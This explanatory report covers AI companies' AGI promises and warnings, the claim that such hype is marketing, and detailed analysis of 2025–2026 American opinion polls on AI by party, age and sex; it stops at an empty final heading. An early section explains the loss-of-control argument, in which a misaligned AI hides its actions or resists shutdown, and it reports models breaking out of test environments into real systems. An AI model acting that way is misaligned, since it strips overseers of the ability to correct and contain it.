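# Public attitudes toward AI and the claim that AI hype is marketing for AGI

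## What AI companies say about AGI and what opinion surveys measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that would match or exceed people at nearly all mental work. Several large technology companies are trying to build it, and their leaders promise that it will make life better for everybody but also warn that it could end in catastrophe. Many critics regard both the promises and the warnings as marketing. Opinion surveys are the main way to find out what the public, the audience for these claims, thinks.

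### What the companies are trying to build

*AGI*, a briefing from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek among the companies that intend to build AGI. OpenAI wrote this aim into its 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, has the same aim, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he uses the term for a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it could be only one or two years away, but could also be considerably further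 off.

Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes a six-level scale, proposed by researchers at Google DeepMind, that runs from "No AI" to "Superhuman". It grades systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it. AGI in the usual sense begins at the level where a system matches the median skilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. METR also lists economic definitions based on $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in the world economy. A company could earn $100 billion from products that cannot do half the jobs in an ordinary office, and a system could outperform skilled people at most mental tasks before anyone had made a profit from it.

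A forecast that AGI is two years away means little unless the speaker defines AGI. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd compared four prominent definitions and argued that the models of early 2026 met none of them, because they beat experts at some mental tasks but did worse than almost anyone at others.

### Promises and warnings

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), promises abundance in *Our principles*, where he lists "universal prosperity" among the company's principles and explains it as "a future where everyone can have an excellent life". Amodei warns of catastrophe, asking his readers to imagine that fifty million geniuses appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. He writes that a competent security official would probably call this "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century".

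Altman and Amodei both express hope and concern about AI. Altman's text includes a passage on new pathogens, and Amodei thinks the odds of coming through the dangers are good. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, also does both. It says that AGI could elevate humanity by "increasing abundance" and that the company would "operate as if these risks are existential". An existential risk here is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

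The argument that a computer program could escape control starts from how developers make AI systems. They train a model on vast amounts of data and feedback, and they cannot fully predict how it will behave. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, gives an example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that looked like the intended one during training but was different. Researchers call a system with such unintended goals misaligned.

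Whatever goal a system is pursuing, it will usually do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off or changes its goal. A capable enough system with the wrong goal might therefore hide what it is doing or resist shutdown, even without malice. Bengio and colleagues add that three things would have to occur together: the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives the system the access to do it.

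Experts disagree about how likely this is. Bengio and colleagues report that some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch problems in time. Amodei rejects the view that disaster is inevitable. He thinks its proponents mistake a loose argument about incentives for a proof, and that real models do not pursue one goal as single-mindedly as the argument requires. He is worried by the weaker claim that capable systems which behave in strange and unpredictable ways will sometimes behave destructively and keep doing so.

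The experiments do not settle the matter either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of traits that a runaway system might show, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself, and called loss of control "weakly plausible". That grade rates the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The paper's main criticism was that the tests took place in artificial settings which may not resemble real use. Three of the six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, so the modest verdict is unlikely to reflect a wish to play down the danger. The review covers only models up to the middle of 2025. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that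 in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Both companies then paused some of their tests, so the incidents fell well short of a permanent loss of control, but they did happen outside the laboratory.

### The two statements of 2023

The warnings reached a wide public in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stress that the letter did not seek a ban on AI research or on products already on the market. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies.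 The institute's *FLI Open Letters* gives the eventual total as 31,810. Musk's own company, xAI, is nevertheless also trying to build AGI.

The second statement, published on 30 May, was one sentence long. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured scientists in the field, as well as Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Amodei and executives from Microsoft also signed, but *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement posted the same day, notes that Meta was absent. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the purpose was to open up discussion and make widely known how many experts took the most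 severe risks seriously.

Complying with the letter would have set a leading laboratory back six months, but the statement did not commit its signatories to anything, and the heads of the three best-known AGI companies signed it. A sceptic could easily conclude that these executives were happy to call their product dangerous as long as they could keep making it.

The same dispute returned on a larger scale in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew more than 100 million views within days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

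### The marketing claim

The critics' argument doesn't require every warning to be a lie. Michael Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, accepts in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the dangers may be real, but argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it. Companies that want to be the most valuable in history have to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and warning that it could kill everyone makes it sound that powerful. Customers who hear that AI might end civilisation are unlikely to doubt that it can handle routine tasks such as answering email.

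The marketing claim is that AI companies' promises and warnings serve to win money, standing or favourable rules on the way to AGI. On this view, both make the product sound enormously powerful, and warnings also help politically because an executive who speaks gravely about danger looks responsible and may get a say in writing the rules.

That explanation is coherent, but it rests only on incentives, and one finding in Serazio's own article seems at odds with it. He studied more than seventy AI commercials, and the themes he reports include empowerment and efficiency, which are very different from extinction. Perhaps people get the fear from the news and the comfort from paid advertising, or perhaps fear does not help sell products.

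Public opinion matters to the claim because AI companies need customers, capital and political consent. As Serazio says, their bets pay out only if people take AI into their work and private lives. Altman concedes that OpenAI buys "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", which somebody has to finance, and Huamani reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. The companies need political consent above all for data centres. Lichtenberg cites a count by the tracking group Data Center Watch, which found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict building.

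Customers, investors and voters may react differently to the same warning. A warning that convinces an investor that AI is powerful may lead a voter to oppose having it in their county. Surveys of the general public provide some evidence about customers and voters, but very little about investors.

### How an opinion survey works

Pollsters cannot question every adult in a country, so they question a sample and infer the views of the rest. This inference is most reliable with a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Pollsters might call randomly generated telephone numbers, or write to randomly chosen addresses and invite people to join a panel. The cheaper alternative is an opt-in panel, which anyone may join, usually online.

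Opt-in polls can give very different results from surveys of randomly recruited people. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) describes an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. Research on AI has relied heavily on the weaker opt-in method. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) examined the sampling in 112 studies from 2014 to 2023. Only 18% used a probability sample, and 43% recruited people online without trying to make them resemble the population.

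Even a random sample ends up unrepresentative, because some people answer more readily than others. Pollsters correct for this by weighting the answers. Suppose women are half the population but 60% of respondents. The pollster then counts each woman as 0.83 of a person (50 divided by 60) and each man as 1.25 (50 divided by 40). If 60% of the women and 40% of the men in the sample worry about AI, the raw result is 52% and the weighted result is 50%. Weighting works only for traits the pollster has measured. An online panel may match the country by age, sex and education and still consist of people unusually fond of computers, which is a serious flaw in a survey about AI.

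Then there is chance. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters normally quote it for *p* = 0.5. With 1,000 respondents, this gives 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000) = 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. If the pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the results would fall within 3 points of the true figure. Halving the margin takes four times as many respondents, or 4,000. The size of the country hardly affects it.

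A poll of 1,000 people may include only 250 under 30, and the margin of error for that group alone is about 6 points. If two polls of 1,000 taken a year apart differ by 3 points, opinion may not have changed at all, because each poll has its own error and the margin on the difference is more than 4 points. Weighting widens all these margins somewhat. These calculations don't apply to opt-in panels, where the main error comes from who chose to join and a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

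The margin of error also doesn't account for how a question is asked. Dreksler and colleagues give an example from a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. In it, 28% of adults thought AI had more risks than benefits and 14% thought the reverse, so a newspaper could truthfully report that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one. But the largest group, 43%, said the risks and benefits were about equal. Without that option, many of them would have had to pick a side, and both of the other figures would have risen.

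American polls from 2026 show the same pattern. Pew offered a middle answer and found that 9% of respondents were more excited than concerned. A Quinnipiac University poll asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% said more good. The questions also differ in other ways, so the middle answer cannot explain the whole gap. It makes sense to compare several surveys, as Roser did with five, and to trust the findings that hold across different wordings.

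Dreksler and colleagues warn that people who support some use of AI do not necessarily intend to use it themselves. Of the survey questions they collected, 88% were about what people know or believe, and only 7% were about behaviour. An opinion about AI is also not the same as an opinion about AGI. Todd estimates that about 10% of the public know what "AGI" stands for.

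## Whether American opinion on AI is polarised

Journalists and pollsters often describe Americans as divided or polarised over AI. These words can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

People disagree when they give different answers, and they are polarised when most of those answers are at opposite ends of the range, with few in the middle. In a country of 100 people where 25 love AI, 25 hate it and 50 have mixed feelings, people disagree about AI but aren't polarised. They would be polarised if 25 of the people with mixed feelings came to love AI and the other 25 came to hate it. This would be true even if Democrats and Republicans each had as many people who love AI as hate it, because polarisation in this sense doesn't depend on party.

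Partisan sorting is a growing match between people's party and their opinion. Suppose that 25% of Americans love AI, 25% hate it and 50% are in between, and that the lovers and haters are each split evenly between the two parties. Ten years later, all the lovers are Republicans and all the haters are Democrats. A national poll would show no change, because the totals are the same. But anyone who knew your party could now make a decent guess at your opinion of AI, and a politician who attacked AI would please one party and annoy the other.

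People may also dislike the other side, which political scientists call affective polarisation. Democrats and Republicans could agree on every question about AI and still dislike each other. Detecting this requires asking people how they feel about each other, such as how warmly they feel toward the other party's voters, but AI surveys mostly ask about the technology.

### The same public in five surveys

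The five surveys from 2026 that Roser compared all used probability samples. Quinnipiac polled by telephone, and the other four questioned members of standing panels.

Three of the surveys offered a middle answer. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years, with five answers from "very positive" to "very negative".

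The other two polls made people choose between a positive and a negative answer. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether AI would do more good or more harm. According to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), the question was about people's day-to-day lives, a narrower subject than AI's effect on society. The Ipsos poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) asked whether AI is good or bad for society.

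| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% | none | 34% |
| ABC News (Ipsos) | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 57% | none | 42% |

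Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row, but the ratio ranges from about 1.4 to 1 in the Ipsos poll to nearly 6 to 1 in Pew's.

Much of this variation seems to come from whether a survey offered a middle answer. The three surveys that did averaged 43% negative and 12% positive, while the two that didn't averaged 56% and 38%. Without a middle answer, the negative share was about 13 points higher and the positive share about 26 points higher, which suggests that people with mixed feelings lean towards AI when they have to choose. This is only a rough inference, and a proper test would give the two versions of one question to random halves of the same sample.

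In the Ipsos poll, only 2% called AI "extremely" good for society, while 17% called it extremely bad. Without these two groups, 40% of the public remains on each side, so the negative majority comes entirely from the difference in size between them. A polarised public would have large groups at both extremes, but this poll found only a modest one at the negative extreme. The Annenberg results are similar but less lopsided, with 21% expecting a very negative impact and 8% a very positive one.

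### Measuring the spread

A common way to put a number on the spread of opinion is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Count each person in the Pew survey as −1 if they are more concerned, 0 if they are equally concerned and excited, and +1 if they are more excited. The three shares add up to 98%, so the mean is

(−0.52 + 0.09) / 0.98 = −0.44.

The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the mean:

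(0.52 + 0.09) / 0.98 − 0.44² = 0.62 − 0.19 = 0.43.

The variance would be 0 if everyone gave the same answer, 0.67 if a third of the public gave each answer, and 1, the maximum, if the public split evenly between the two ends. Americans' answers to this question are less spread out than random answers would be.

Americans' views have also moved closer together. In November 2021, Pew Research Center found 37% more concerned than excited, 18% more excited than concerned and 45% in the middle, a variance of 0.51. Pew worded the question slightly differently that year, but the variance was 0.48 in December 2022, when it first used the present wording, and about 0.45 in the surveys from 2023 to 2025. Concern rose mainly because enthusiasts and people in the middle became more concerned than excited.

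A shrinking middle is not enough to establish polarisation, because opinion may be moving in only one direction. In Gallup's surveys, the share who saw equal amounts of harm and good in AI fell from 57% in 2025 (Gallup, 2025) to 52% in 2026. The share who saw more harm rose from 31% to 39%, while the share who saw more good fell from about 12% to 9%.

However, variance can be misleading. A country with 88% concerned, 12% excited and nobody in between would have almost the same variance as the real one, and so would a country with 57% in the middle and the rest split equally between the two ends. Variance depends even more on the answers a poll offers. With the same coding, the Ipsos poll gives 0.98, close to the maximum, because hardly anyone could answer 0. This difference doesn't show that Americans polarised between June and October. Variance is useful for following one question over time,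 but almost useless for comparing different questions.

Putting hope and fear on a single scale also makes it hard to tell ambivalence from indifference. A person who is both thrilled and terrified by AI scores 0 on the Pew question, and so may someone who has barely thought about it. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) avoided this by asking about risks and benefits separately. In their online survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, 86% thought AI at least somewhat risky for society and 75% thought it at least somewhat beneficial, so at least 60% must have thought it was both. Eom and colleagues conclude that AI is not a polarised issue, and it's hard to disagree when the figures show that most people are ambivalent rather than neutral.

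### A poll with an even split

Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) looks like an exception. It reports a survey from the start of October 2026 in which 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably. In September the same pollster had found 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable.

An NBC News poll also measured favourable and unfavourable views of AI. It surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March and found 26% favourable and 46% negative (The Washington Times, 2026). The negative share is almost the same as in Navigator's poll, but the favourable share is lower, and 28% of voters held neither view, against 9% in Navigator's. This fits the pattern in the five surveys, where people with mixed feelings who took a side tended to favour AI.

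The lack of a middle answer can't explain the whole difference, because the Ipsos poll also lacked one and found 57% negative only a few days after Navigator's. Perhaps people answer differently when asked about society. ABC News reports that when Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for respondents personally, 50% said good and 49% said bad, which is close to Navigator's result. But Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life and still found a clear negative majority, which weakens this explanation.

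Navigator's sample may also have been unusual, but its respondents don't look especially keen on AI. Some 22% said they never use it, while 21% of Annenberg's randomly recruited panel had not used it in the past month. This check is reassuring but not conclusive, because it compares how many people use AI, not how many like it.

The change in Navigator's results between September and October may be partly due to chance. The balance of favourable over unfavourable views rose by 10 points, and in random samples of 1,000 people chance alone could produce a change of about 8 points. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in late winter and early summer, and the share expecting a negative impact on the country moved by only about 2 points, well within the margin of error. A real swing within a month would be surprising, although President Trump held a much-publicised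 meeting with AI executives in late September. The safest reading is that Navigator found roughly the same share of people with negative views as the other polls, but that people with lukewarm views answered more favourably.

### How the parties changed places

None of this rules out partisan sorting, since overall opinion can stay the same while the parties move in opposite directions. Something like this has happened, though the figures are a little odd.

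Republicans used to be more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited about AI, but the latest survey shows the reverse. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, and *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (Tech Brew, 2025) puts the share of Republicans about 15 points higher. For 2023, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) gives 46% for Democrats, and its figures imply 59% for Republicans. By June 2025 the parties were level, at 51% and 50%. Roser reports that the shares were 56% for Democrats and 49% for Republicans in the latest survey, which Pew carried out in June 2026 and published by party in September. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

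Democratic concern has risen by 25 points in five years, while Republican concern rose, fell back and is now a few points above where it started. Democrats have overtaken Republicans, but the gap of 7 points is only about half as wide as it was in 2021 or 2023, so party predicts a person's answer less well than it did then. If partisan sorting is under way, it began only after the parties were level in 2025, and one survey since then is weak evidence of a trend.

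Party is also a poor guide to attitudes toward AI in absolute terms. If the five answers in the Annenberg survey are scored from −1 for "very negative" to +1 for "very positive", Democrats average −0.23 and Republicans −0.12. This difference accounts for less than 1% of the variance among supporters of the two parties, and the rest is disagreement within each party. Even age matters more, as the gap in the share expecting a negative impact is over three times as large between the youngest and oldest adults as between the parties.

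The parties look further apart when people have to choose a side. In the Ipsos poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society, while 51% of Republicans called it good. That 4-point lead among Republicans is within the margin of error for a group of that size, so they may not favour AI overall.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes the clearest reversal, which appears in the National AI Opinion Monitor. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. Overall confidence hardly moved and stood at 46%, so the national figure alone does not show the change.

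This reversal isn't polarisation, and strictly speaking it isn't growing sorting either, because party predicted the answer about as well in 2024 (an 11-point gap) as in 2026 (a 12-point gap). The Rutgers samples were large (4,767 and 5,154 adults) but not random. Pew's random panel shows movement in the same direction, so the Rutgers sampling is unlikely to have produced the whole effect. Views of AI companies have also diverged by party. According to a May report in The Washington Times (2026), based on the Axios Harris ranking of corporate reputations, Democrats and Republicans viewed these companies about equally well in 2024, but Democrats have since come to view them less favourably and Republicans more favourably.

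### Why the parties may have switched

Perhaps the simplest explanation is that people trust AI more when their own party is in charge of it. Anderson and Bishop report a survey from March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats. Democrats trusted the EU more than the United States, so they evidently hadn't lost faith in AI regulation itself. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows the same change in doubts about the government's ability to regulate AI.

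The change of government explains the Rutgers result well, because whether AI will act in the public interest depends a good deal on who oversees it. It explains the trend in general concern less well. Democratic concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when Joe Biden was president, and by only 10 points over the next three years, so something else must have caused at least the earlier rise.

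Voters may also follow what their leaders say, which is plausible for Republicans. ABC News notes that Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and in September he met with executives and urged their companies to regulate themselves. After the meeting, Navigator Research found that the share of Republicans with a favourable view of AI had risen from 47% to 54%. But it had been 55% the previous December, so the meeting may only have reversed a drop caused by a month of alarming news.

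Democratic leaders are a much less likely cause of the shift among Democratic voters. In mid-September, Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* that neither party was willing to exploit the public's mistrust of AI companies before the midterm elections. Democratic voters had already changed their minds by then, so if anything the politicians lagged behind them.

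The heads of the companies could also serve as cues, since Americans have strong partisan feelings about some of them. Navigator found that Elon Musk's net favourability was +31 points among Republicans but −20 among the public as a whole. About 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with Sam Altman and 83% with Dario Amodei. Their personal reputations are therefore unlikely to have driven many voters to or from AI, though their warnings may still reach people who couldn't name them.

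Another possible explanation is that Democrats' jobs are more exposed to AI. *AI anxiety is mostly a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) reports that the counties whose workers are most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024. In the Annenberg survey of February and March 2026, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Job exposure seems a good reason for Democrats to be more worried now, but it doesn't explain the reversal, because the kinds of work people do in each county cannot have changed much since 2024. Workers might have become aware of the threat only recently, and Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. But then Republicans in exposed jobs should also have become more concerned, and Republican concern has been flat since 2025.

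The change of government is the best-supported explanation for the reversal in trust, and job exposure may have added to Democratic worries. But almost all of the evidence is about timing. A survey that interviewed different people before and after 2024 can't show whether individuals changed their minds about AI or changed their party. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to have followed the same people from before the 2024 election, recording their jobs, party and views on AI.

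### What the parties want done

While Democrats and Republicans swapped positions on confidence, they continued to hold similar views on regulation. Rutgers University found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks. Among all adults, 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, surveyed 2,140 randomly recruited adults in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. Eight in ten adults gave high priority to human control, and the same share did so for protecting workers. The parties differed over environmental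 harm and competition with other countries.

The widest partisan gaps over AI are on subjects that Americans argued about long before ChatGPT, and they seem to carry over from those older disagreements. In the Annenberg survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment. In the Ipsos poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality. The gap on privacy in the Annenberg survey was only 9 points, and large majorities of both parties expected harm.

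It is easy for respondents to agree on aims. A person can call both human control and innovation very important without deciding what to do when they conflict, and "strict regulation" could mean almost anything. More specific questions bring out some disagreement. According to Labow, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too quickly. Annenberg found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans think the government has done too little to regulate it, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider split over whether the risks are very serious. But very few people take the opposite position. In the AP-NORC survey, 8% of adults said AI was developing too slowly, and in the Annenberg survey only 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans thought the government had regulated it too much. Republicans who don't want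 more regulation mostly think the present amount is about right.

Opposition to new data centres has grown in both parties. Between the two Annenberg surveys, about four months apart, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The question concerns something concrete that might happen near the respondent's home, so the answers are harder to dismiss as casual agreement.

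It is unknown whether people who like AI and people who fear it have come to dislike one another. Rutgers University found that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, but this figure does not measure anger at the people who use it.

Voters have not settled on a party to handle AI either. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Navigator found a 9-point lead for the Democrats, while a New York Times/Siena poll found a small edge for the Republicans (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). In Navigator's poll, 44% trusted neither side or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration. Party leaders therefore have a lot of room to shape opinion. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi 2026) reports that by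 the end of October Democrats were using anxiety about AI to rally voters for the next presidential election. If Republican politicians respond by defending the industry, the 7-point gap in Pew's figures will probably grow.

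## Who accepts AI tools, by age, sex, income, country and use

Political party only weakly predicts what Americans think of AI. How often they use it is a much better predictor, and age, sex and income matter too. How these groups compare depends on which attitude toward AI a poll measures.

Use means actually using an AI tool, for example by typing questions into a chatbot. Acceptance is willingness to use AI for a particular task, or to have others use it on you, as when an employer uses software to sort job applications. Approval is a good opinion of AI in general. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, notes that researchers often treat terms like these as interchangeable.

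An accountant might use a chatbot every day because her firm requires it, but refuse to let one judge her mortgage application and wish that nobody had invented the technology. Required use is common. In the Rutgers University survey from the summer of 2026, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI.

### Use is rising while approval falls

Quinnipiac University polled Americans on their use and approval of AI in April 2025 and March 2026. The share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%, and the share who had used them to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. The share who expected more good than harm fell by only 4 points, to 34%, so on balance most of the increase came from people who previously had no opinion.

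Pew's data show even faster adoption. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used them daily. In 2024, Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, so someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would have counted as a user then but might not have in 2026. If anything, the change in wording hides some of the growth.

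The Rutgers survey found that 72% of respondents had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024. The 72% is probably too high for the country as a whole because the sample came from an online opt-in panel. Comparing groups within the sample is more useful. Daily users were about as likely to say they were worried about AI (48%) as all adults (50%).

Surveys disagree on whether approval of AI is falling. The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC* found that positive views of AI's effect on society had grown into a majority by December 2025, although only 34% of the public had high confidence in AI tools. But in Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026), the share of people choosing AI's potential to improve their lives over its risks to them fell from about 52% in 2020 to 43% in January 2026. Quinnipiac and Gallup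 also found opinion becoming more negative, and they recruit their respondents at random, so South Carolina's result looks like the exception.

### Age

Young adults use AI the most, yet in several surveys they are the most pessimistic about it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues found in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) that 66% of Americans aged 18 to 29 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. In the younger group, 48% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of the older group. Similar shares expected a positive impact (14% and 15%), but only 8% of the younger group weren't sure, compared with 21% of the older group. Excluding people who weren't sure, the gap in pessimism shrinks from 13 points to 8.

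Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows that young adults have quickly become more negative about AI. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, compared with 39% of all adults in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of under-30s who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

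Gallup found that pessimism about AI rose more among under-30s than in any other age group. Quinnipiac's two polls, however, show similar rises in three generations, with the share expecting more harm than good up 13 points in Generation Z (born from 1997 on), 12 points among millennials and 15 points in Generation X. Generation Z stands out mainly because it was the most hopeful generation in the first poll, when 47% expected more good than harm. That share fell to 36% in the second.

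About a quarter of the voters in the March poll by NBC News (2026) were under 35. AI's net rating (the positive share minus the negative) was −44 among voters aged 18 to 34, −41 among women aged 18 to 49, and +2 among men over 50. The Washington Times presented the first two ratings as those of men and women aged 18 to 34, a comparison NBC did not make.

Other polls also find younger people more favourable to AI than older people. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people through online panels in March. Optimists led pessimists by 11 points among those aged 18 to 34 but trailed by 4 points among those aged 65 and over. Everything-PR's *Does Daily AI Use Predict Views of AI?* (2026) reports a February poll of likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, in which AI's net rating was +25 among under-45s and −10 among those aged 45 and over.

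Sampling probably explains part of the conflict. Blue Rose and Data for Progress polled online, where people comfortable with computers are easier to recruit, while Pew and Gallup use randomly recruited panels. The questions also differ. YouGov (2026) found that younger adults were more likely than older ones to trust AI, but a person can trust a chatbot's answers and still expect the technology to be bad for the country. The age brackets matter too. In Research!America's survey, 60% of those aged 18 to 24 chose the risks, while 57% of those aged 25 to 34 chose the benefits, so a poll that groups everyone under 35 together may average two groups that disagree.

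Heavy use does not seem to have made young Americans fond of AI, and their opinion of it seems to have fallen quickly. It is less clear that they are the most hostile generation. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll of a random sample, 55% of Generation Z and 58% of baby boomers expected AI to do more harm than good.

Fear for jobs is a likely reason for the cooling. Gallup found that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, and Quinnipiac found a rise from 61% to 81% in Generation Z. Young people's experience with chatbots may be another reason. In Pew's data, 20% of adults under 30 think using chatbots hurts their creativity, which works out to about 30% of chatbot users in that age group. Among users aged 65 and over, the share is about 9%.

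### Sex

Women have almost caught up with men in using chatbots. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 39% of men and 28% of women had used one in 2024, rising to 50% and 47% in 2026. Men are still more likely to use them every day (27% compared with 20%).

NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) also describes a narrowing gap between men and women, but its evidence is weaker than Pew's, which comes from a survey of 5,119 people. NORC questioned between 1,090 and 1,245 randomly recruited adults in each of three surveys in 2025. Men led women in personal use by 12 percentage points in April, 7 in August and 9 in November, and in use at work by 14, 8 and 12. Each survey included roughly 550 people of each sex, which gives each gap a margin of error of about 6 points, so the changes between surveys could easily be due to chance.

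The gap between men's and women's approval of AI has not narrowed. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, 46% of men and 30% of women expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. A year later, the figures had fallen to 42% and 26%, leaving the gap at 16 points. Pew found that men were twice as likely as women to expect AI to have a positive effect on society (22% against 11%).

Men may get more out of AI tools than women do. In a Pew survey, 35% of men and 25% of women said chatbots help their productivity. But people who already like AI may be quicker to credit it with helping them, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

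### Education and income

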